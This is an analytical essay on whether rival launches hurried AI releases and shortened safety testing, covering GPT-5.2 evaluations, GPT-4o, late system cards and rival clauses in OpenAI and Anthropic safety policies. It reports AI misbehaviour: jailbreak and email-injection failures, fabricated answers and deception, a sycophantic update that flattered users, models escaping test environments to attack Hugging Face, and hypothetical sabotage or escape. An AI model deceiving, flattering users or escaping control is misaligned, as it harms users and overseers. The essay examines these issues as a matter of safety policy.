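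The two main versions of GPT-5.2 had different results. GPT-5.2 Instant answers quickly, while GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it replies. The table gives the percentage of answers that OpenAI's graders found acceptable. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use.

| Test | Instant, 5.1 | Instant, 5.2 | Thinking, 5.1 | Thinking, 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3 | 99.5 | 68.4 | 91.5 |
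| Emotional reliance | 94.5 | 93.8 | 78.5 | 95.5 |
| Self-harm | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| Hate | 89.7 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 92.3 |
| Harassment | 83.6 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 85.9 |
| Help with illicit acts | 85.3 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| Known tricks for getting forbidden answers | 97.6 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 97.5 |
| Instructions hidden in emails | 57.5 | 99.7 | 81.1 | 97.8 |

At launch, Simo said that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety". That was a fair description of Thinking, which improved in ten of the 11 categories of forbidden content and already had a perfect score in the other, extremism. It overstated the results for Instant, which improved in five categories and got worse in five. The large gains against instructions hidden in emails show resistance to familiar attacks but are much weaker evidence of resistance to new ones, because OpenAI drew those tests from the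 same data that it used for training.

Instant's most worrying result was that its failure rate against known jailbreaks, or tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI found that some of these failures were errors by the automated grader, but that others reflected a real decline in performance in cases involving illicit acts. It said it would investigate for future updates. Instant also refused fewer requests for sexualised text, and OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT to reduce the effect.

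When OpenAI removed an image and then asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about it, the model invented an answer 88.8% of the time if the instructions demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser instructions, GPT-5.2 still did so 54% of the time. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model following instructions too literally. However, in a sample of real conversations collected before release, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, which matters more for most users.

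A cautious company might have delayed Instant until it had fixed the jailbreak problem. OpenAI may have been in a hurry, but it had done something similar a month earlier. GPT-5.1 Thinking was worse than GPT-5 on harassment, hate and sexual content, and its score for images connected with self-harm fell from 97.6% to 93.6%. OpenAI launched it anyway and promised further improvements. The company was therefore willing to release a model with known weaknesses before Gemini 3 appeared. Competition may still have played a part, since OpenAI released GPT-5.1 during a code orange, but the earlier release is evidence against blaming the code red.

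It is also unclear whether the memo's demand for fewer refusals made GPT-5.2 more permissive. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models on one biology test because it refused more of the questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, called the model "heavily constrained and censored". OpenAI had probably made most of the relevant choices before Altman wrote the memo.

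The system card doesn't include the dates of the tests or the number of days Irregular and Apollo had, so outsiders still lack the clearest evidence of whether OpenAI hurried the tests. OpenAI also gives little detail about some of its own tests. The software developer Simon Willison had complained about this in November, when he found "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests of forbidden content involved beyond the names of the categories. Without that detail, readers of a system card can't tell whether a test with the same name has become less thorough.

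### After the launch

OpenAI kept up a fast pace of releases after GPT-5.2. On 16 December it released a new image generator, an area where Altman had asked for improvements in his memo. On 18 December it released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, with its own safety document. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) described protections in the product and additional training against harmful tasks.

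OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January 2026, after eight weeks, with a second large product update. It told Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford that this code red was longer than its earlier ones because of the holidays. The earlier ones responded to threats that included DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Anthropic's Claude. It is unclear whether OpenAI formally ended the code red on schedule.

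Google proved less of a threat than Altman had expected. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025) reported this in December, when he already expected to leave the code red in January. OpenAI had therefore reorganised its work because of losses he feared, before they arrived. The quick response may have limited those losses, but GPT-5.2 had not been out long enough to explain much of the difference.

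DT Next's *High-wire act* describes later internal messages in which Simo told employees that OpenAI had to "nail productivity" and catch up where competitors such as Anthropic were dominant. She also called this situation a "code red". OpenAI shifted its attention to coding tools and business customers, and senior officials said that doing everything at once had put the company on the defensive, as Neuron Makers reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. By then OpenAI had also resumed building advertising products for ChatGPT, so at least one of the projects that the December memo had pushed aside was delayed only briefly.

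## Have rivals' launches hurried other releases?

OpenAI hurried at least two products for fear of a rival without any known code red, according to people familiar with the launches. They say a rumour about a competing chatbot led Altman to give staff two weeks to produce what became ChatGPT, and that OpenAI timed GPT-4o to come out the day before a Google event. OpenAI disputes the GPT-4o account. There is also good evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests and that several developers published safety results late, but little evidence that a particular rival launch was the reason.

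### ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, was working on a chatbot. Altman told employees to produce a competitor as quickly as possible, according to four people who spoke to Reuters for a June 2026 article, which Daily Sabah republished as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. One of them recalled the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumour may have brought the release forward by more than three months.

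Two weeks was feasible because OpenAI already had most of the parts. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working on a chat interface. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models work without writing out their reasoning, dates to March 2022. So the rush was mostly to turn an existing model into a product.

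Earlier accounts give somewhat different reasons for the decision. The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives worried that other companies might release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialised products, then changed its mind in November because those products had not caught on internally and tools like the image generator Stable Diffusion had made AI popular. The Forbes passage, quoted in Willison (2025), does not mention Anthropic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored" by ChatGPT.

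These accounts can all be true. OpenAI had a chatbot it wasn't using, its alternatives had disappointed, and the rumour gave Altman a reason to act at once. But executives talking to Forbes had little reason to reveal their fear of a small competitor. The people who talked to Reuters did so more than three years later, when the two companies were openly feuding and preparing to sell shares to the public, and they may remember Anthropic as more important than it seemed at the time. Both companies declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives.

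Anthropic was in less of a hurry than OpenAI feared. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. It released Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then, Reuters reported, spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. If OpenAI had known this, it might have kept to a slower schedule. Anthropic's experience also shows other developers that waiting can put them behind their rivals without keeping chatbots from the public.

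It is much less clear that the hurry made ChatGPT less safe. None of these accounts describes a safety test that OpenAI skipped. Altman introduced ChatGPT as an "early demo", and the number of people who used it surprised its makers, so they may have prepared briefly because they thought the launch was minor. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. GPT-4 still came out in March 2023, so the fear that led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT apparently didn't lead it to release the more powerful model earlier.

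### GPT-4o and Google's event

The evidence that a rival affected safety testing is stronger for GPT-4o. OpenAI scheduled the model's debut for 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present new AI features at its annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to take attention away from Google and avoid the impression that Google was pulling ahead. Safety staff had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They pleaded for an extension with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but she told them the date could not change.

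Murati had granted similar requests when the date mattered less, so her different answers are rare comparative evidence. However, this part of the story comes from one anonymous source, who didn't name the models she had delayed.

The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the same tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, agreed that the tests had been "squeezed" into a single week but said that a week was enough.

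The representative also said OpenAI had prepared carefully. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. Staff rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

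This was a sensible way to test a model against a fixed deadline. The fallback plan would have protected the public from any danger the team could find in a week, but not from one that took longer. The representative said the team's conclusion afterwards was "Let's not do it again". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

Kahn and colleagues report that the tests were still not fully complete or verified at launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. A researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. The company had promised not to release a model with a "high" risk in any category. OpenAI replied that the later tests used a flawed method and that "medium" was the correct rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System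 Card* calls the persuasion score "borderline medium". OpenAI may well be right, but with more time its staff could have debated the rating before the launch.

OpenAI also said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. This is hard to reconcile with the fallback plan, under which bad test results would have changed the model but not the date. The plan does not prove that OpenAI chose the date because of Google. The evidence for that is the anonymous accounts and the date itself.

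Four months later OpenAI hurried another release, though it had no rival's event to beat. Altman pushed to release o1, a model that reasons before answering, almost as soon as the company had trained it. Kahn and colleagues' source said he wanted to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company hoped to raise as much as $7 billion at the time. Many of Murati's teams objected that o1 was not ready, and after the launch staff continued refinements that they would normally have finished beforehand. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, responded that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

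Competition can also be a reason not to release a model. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 about future models that could speed up AI research. In 10 interviews, researchers mentioned financial pressure as a reason for companies to release such models. One startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive". But in 12, researchers expected companies to keep the models to themselves so that rivals could not use them to catch up.

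### Could the dates be a coincidence?

Launches by rival companies often fall close together. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people will bet that OpenAI is "soon to follow and vice versa". But companies now release models so often that many launches would fall close together by chance.

Suppose a rival makes eight major releases a year, on random days and independently of each other. Another company's launch is within a week of one of them if the rival's release falls in the 15 days centered on the launch. On average, 8 × 15/365, or 0.33, of the rival's releases fall in that window, so the chance that none does is e^(−0.33), or 72%. The launch therefore has a 28% chance of falling within a week of a rival's release, even if neither company pays any attention to the other. With two such rivals, the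 average doubles to 0.66 and the chance rises to 48%.

The table gives the same calculation for other windows and rates.

| Rivals' releases per year, combined | Within 1 day | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 28% | 47% |
| 10 | 8% | 34% | 55% |
| 16 | 12% | 48% | 72% |

The middle row is close to the real rate if only the most important models count. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of how share prices respond to AI, uses 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek between January 2024 and April 2026. That is about 12 a year, so each company's four rivals together release roughly ten a year. At that rate, about a third of launches would fall within a week of a rival's by chance.

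Counting smaller models and new features as well produces many more matches. Releases have also become more frequent. *Think Fast* lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 almost three years apart, but five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between May 2025 and April 2026.

A company's launches might often fall close to a rival's just by chance. Suppose a company makes ten launches, and five of them fall within a week of a release by a rival that makes eight a year. Chance alone would produce at least five such matches about 12% of the time. An observer who checked several companies could easily find one with a record like this.

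Real release dates aren't random, which makes coincidences even more common. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a burst of releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI launched models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same few weeks. The paper argues that developers choose this period because they expect their rivals to. That is plausible for the Chinese companies, which want attention during a holiday when people spend a lot of time online, but the paper gives no evidence of how the American companies chose their dates.

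Competition could also lead to close launch dates without any loss of safety. A company might finish testing a model, then hold it until a rival makes an announcement. The launch would look hurried even though the company had delayed it. The accounts of Murati's refusal are therefore much better evidence than the one-day gap between GPT-4o and Google's conference.

### The flattering update

OpenAI's best-documented mistake with GPT-4o had less to do with hurry. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an updated version in ChatGPT that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began fully withdrawing the update on 28 April.

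OpenAI had tested versions of the update on small groups of users. A version that staff called "HH" was the favourite because people returned to it more often, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Managers approved HH even though the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried it and warned that it was too "sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

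OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, confirms that the user tests were positive and that some expert testers had doubts, but it describes a vaguer warning than the Times does. The testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the Times is right, managers overruled a specific and accurate warning, whereas on OpenAI's account they had to weigh good test results against a general sense of unease. OpenAI admitted that launching the update was "the wrong call".

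OpenAI believed that training on users' one-click ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery. Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Another month of the same tests would probably not have stopped this update, and the people who did notice a problem noticed it before the launch.

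The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these cases occurred outside the few days when the April update was live, and the version OpenAI restored also had problems with flattery.

OpenAI did not mention competitors in its explanation. The Times reported that under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the share of people who came back each day or week had become a main measure of success. Competition makes keeping users more urgent, but a company with no rivals would also want people to return. This case is therefore good evidence that commercial goals can outweigh a safety concern, but weak evidence about the effect of races.

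OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when users like the model. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Less time for testing

Two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). In *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, Chivers (2025) linked the story to a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race. When a journalist later asked OpenAI about the report,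 a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Testing time probably did fall, given the accounts of eight sources, and a comparison with the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 shows how far. Some of the reduction may have been harmless, because models released more often tend to differ less from one another, and staff can repeat automated tests instead of inventing new ones. But releases are more frequent partly because of competition, so competition can steadily reduce testing time even when no single rival's launch is responsible.

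Anthropic, like OpenAI, has kept outside tests short. It gave testers only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models. Anthropic promised from the start to put safety first, so its short deadlines suggest that brief testing has spread beyond companies known for haste.

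Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers given three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing tests and standard tricks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. OpenAI's preparedness team could finish its work on GPT-4o in a week because it had planned the tests in advance, which outside testers can't always do for an unfamiliar model.

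Longer tests have drawbacks too. They take up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the testers examine a different version from the one the public gets.

Researchers do not appear to have published a systematic comparison of testing times before and after rivals' launches. If developers released testing dates for a few dozen models, researchers could see whether testing periods shrink after a rival's launch or have become shorter everywhere.

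### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It had promised three times to publish safety information about its most powerful models: at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted Google as saying that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

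Google also said that the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. This was a weak excuse, because anyone could already use the model for free. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter that accused Google of breaking its promises and asked it to publish exact testing timelines in future. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

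A late model card does not necessarily mean late testing. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them but preferred to hold the results until all its users had the model. The first would be much worse. Google's statement that it tested the model before release supports the second, but outsiders cannot check this without dates for the individual tests.

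Bankston and Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, both blamed competition for the industry's declining standards. They may be right, but a change in American policy in the same months also contributed. The new Trump administration had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had called for growth to take priority over safety. A company that no longer expected the American government to complain had less reason to publish on time, whatever its rivals were doing.

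OpenAI also published safety documentation late. It launched Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 and declined to publish a safety report, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That argument makes some sense, since a weaker model is less likely to introduce a new danger, but it also lets the company decide which of its releases need a report.

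xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed, according to the article republished as Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. A rival's launch in the summer of 2025 cannot explain a practice that was already normal at the company.

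The only large count of published safety tests covers Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results published by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis did not provide comparable figures for American developers or examine whether disclosure became rarer as competition increased, so its count cannot separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of weak rules and long-standing habit.

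Developers can publish a system card before releasing a model. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos while withholding the model from the general public, according to Zvi in *Claude Mythos*.

### Complaints from inside OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during capability tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would be released on time, and they added no security measures, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

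The Times saw messages from the exchange, which makes it better evidence than the recollections about GPT-4o. It shows executives using a release schedule as a reason not to slow down for security, but not what had determined that schedule. Competition is a likely influence, since OpenAI's leaders were worried about Anthropic in 2026 and had used the phrase "code red" about it, but the executives did not mention a rival in the reported exchange. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took safety concerns seriously and had slowed some development, but admitted that it needed to improve its security faster.

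David Robinson, who had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, made a broader complaint when he resigned that autumn. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so with GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier.

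## What do company safety rules say about rivals?

OpenAI's safety rules allow it to weaken a safeguard if another developer has built a dangerous model without comparable protections. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever done so under this rule. Anthropic rejected that reasoning in 2023 but had adopted a version of it by 2025. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay its most advanced models only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful too. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

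### OpenAI's provision

OpenAI added its provision in April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks, and has not put comparable safeguards in place. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only under these conditions:

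- It has "rigorously" confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival could make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. OpenAI's announcement describes a rival that "releases" such a system, but the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the safeguards on an unreleased model.

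Being behind a rival does not alone trigger the provision. When Altman declared the code red in December 2025, Gemini 3's test scores and growing audience would not have met the conditions, because OpenAI would have needed evidence that Google's safeguards were weaker than its own. The provision still drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

A less prominent passage could have a similar effect. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". It looks at rival models that have crossed the same thresholds and at public evidence of how their developers protect them. OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to this judgement, so a rival's carelessness could make OpenAI's existing safeguards seem good enough without OpenAI formally changing its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish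 its reasons for major launches, but it may redact or summarise them.

The provision still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In September, it judged Astra under the same framework, and its account of that decision links to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite it announced in August.

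OpenAI would have to announce any use of the provision. It strengthened its safeguards for Astra and delayed the launch, although it could have cited competitors as a reason not to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the urgency of the company's safety work mainly to the dangers of its own models, namely the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability.

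### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic (2023) began with a much stricter position. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training or delay a launch whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It measured the models' danger against a world without other advanced AI. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

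Anthropic's policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that other AI systems could help prevent. An ordinary commercial competitor would not have qualified, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before loosening its rules. The company was adopting the policy "unilaterally", according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

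By May 2025 Anthropic had changed its mind. In another footnote, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government for regulation.

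This was looser than OpenAI's provision, because Anthropic could act on a forecast and did not promise to stay safer than the rival. The change reversed Anthropic's position on a question it had once considered important enough to settle explicitly. It probably dates from October 2024, when Anthropic last made large revisions, but the company's change log does not mention it.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and gave competition as the reason. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, Anthropic said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.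 Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone.

Anthropic's rules changed greatly between 2025 and 2026 for a model that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In 2025, Anthropic required security at least strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model that reached a similar threshold. In 2026, it recommends roughly that level of security to all developers. For itself, it promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an outside review, but it does not guarantee how safe such a model would be.

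Anthropic also made three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern these very advanced models.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety, it will do at least as well as they do, and delay if necessary.
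- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in what people usually mean by a race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this is much weaker than the commitment it made in 2023.

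The new policy does add some checks. If the danger from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but when this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's safety work, must approve the report.

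Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi pointed out that the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a later post, thezvi added that many people had relied on such promises when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the rewrite, replied that the specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better.

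Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so nobody should have taken the 2023 commitments as permanent. But the critics are right that this was more than an ordinary revision, because in the first version Anthropic had considered and rejected the excuse that other companies' models are dangerous too.

Other developers have used similar reasoning. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

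### Does one company's restraint help?

The case for these clauses is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a careless company has released a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, a terrorist blocked by Anthropic's safeguards can use that model instead. Anthropic's strict safeguards then prevent little harm, though they may still cost it money and drive away customers.

The same reasoning works badly for accidents. A model that sabotages its developer's work or escapes the developer's control does as much damage whether or not a rival's model is also dangerous. Suppose a careless company runs a 1% risk of causing such a catastrophe. If a second company becomes equally careless and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second company has almost doubled the danger, even though it is no worse than its competitor. Both OpenAI's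 and Anthropic's rules cover these dangers. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully should rule out a change in such a case, if the company applies it honestly.

The main objection is that every company can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose companies A and B each block 95% of dangerous requests, while C blocks 50%. A cites C and lowers its own figure to 80%. B can now cite two competitors instead of one, and it has a reason to, because it is losing customers to A (the next section explains when firms match each other this way).

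OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the company it cites would limit the damage. If A and B both kept to such a rule, neither could fall below C. But both could still drop to 51%, which would leave the public much less safe than before. Anthropic's 2025 footnote did not set even this limit. OpenAI's limit also depends on outsiders being able to rank safeguards on one scale, which is difficult if one company refuses dangerous requests and another checks who its users are.

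Rules about rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them some assurance that they won't fall behind Anthropic by being careful, and its promise to copy better safeguards could spread good ideas. Both promises depend on companies being able to show each other what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

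### How a mistake could lower a standard

A company can easily be wrong about its rivals. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT in 2022 because of a rumour about Anthropic, which was holding its own chatbot back. Safeguards are even harder to observe than launch plans, and a developer may test a model without publishing the results, as xAI's adviser said the company did with Grok 4.

Suppose a rival releases a model that could help novices make biological weapons. The rival has good safeguards but has published nothing about them. OpenAI could then make a mistake in the following way.

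1. OpenAI's staff establish that the model is capable enough to be dangerous, and take the missing documents as a sign of missing safeguards. Thorough attempts to get forbidden help from the model might correct them, but OpenAI has not specified what it means by rigorous confirmation.
2. They assess whether weaker safeguards at OpenAI would increase the overall risk. Because they believe the rival's model already helps anyone who asks, they conclude that the increase would be small.
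3. OpenAI sets its new safeguards above the level it attributes to the rival. That level is too low, so OpenAI may end up less protective than the rival really is.
4. OpenAI announces the change, and the rival can publish evidence that OpenAI was wrong.

One false belief about a rival could be enough to satisfy every condition that comes before the announcement. The announcement may then come too late if OpenAI has already launched its model. If the Safety Advisory Group made the same mistake when judging baseline risk, OpenAI might not have to announce anything, and the rival might never learn of the error.

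Under its 2025 footnote, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards because it wrongly expected a careless rival to cross a threshold within weeks, even if nobody had built a model that crossed it.

Anthropic's current policy requires even less. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead of everyone else, but an impressive demonstration convinces its leaders that a rival is only three months behind. Because they no longer believe they have a significant lead, their promise to delay no longer applies. The policy would then require them to wait only if they had strong evidence that all their close rivals were careful. The board and the trust may still have to approve the decision, but they would see the same mistaken account of the competition. Outside reviewers might catch the error, but they have 30 days to comment, and the board can decide before they finish.

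If OpenAI cannot tell how careful a rival is, it is not allowed to use its provision and must keep its safeguards, whereas the same uncertainty means that Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals does not apply. This makes Anthropic's policy more vulnerable to exaggerated talk of a race, because a false impression that a rival is close could release the company from its promise without anyone formally lowering a standard.

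### How much do outsiders limit this discretion?

Outsiders would struggle to notice if most companies lowered the standards in their safety rules. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices already used in the group would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

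Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. This matters especially for rules about rivals, because if a company had stated a maximum risk in advance, readers could see when it used a competitor's behaviour to justify exceeding it. A company can reinterpret a word like "acceptable" without changing the text. Most of the frameworks also left it unclear who could veto a decision.

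The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety rules, which removed some firm commitments but strengthened outside review.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, gives such documents some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic added a clause about rivals to a framework covered by the law, it would now have to explain the change.

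But the law does not forbid such clauses. A company that lowers a safeguard as its framework permits has not violated the framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and the fines are small for companies that raise billions of dollars.

Both companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic addresses SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If courts treat only the compliance documents as binding, a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without paying a fine.

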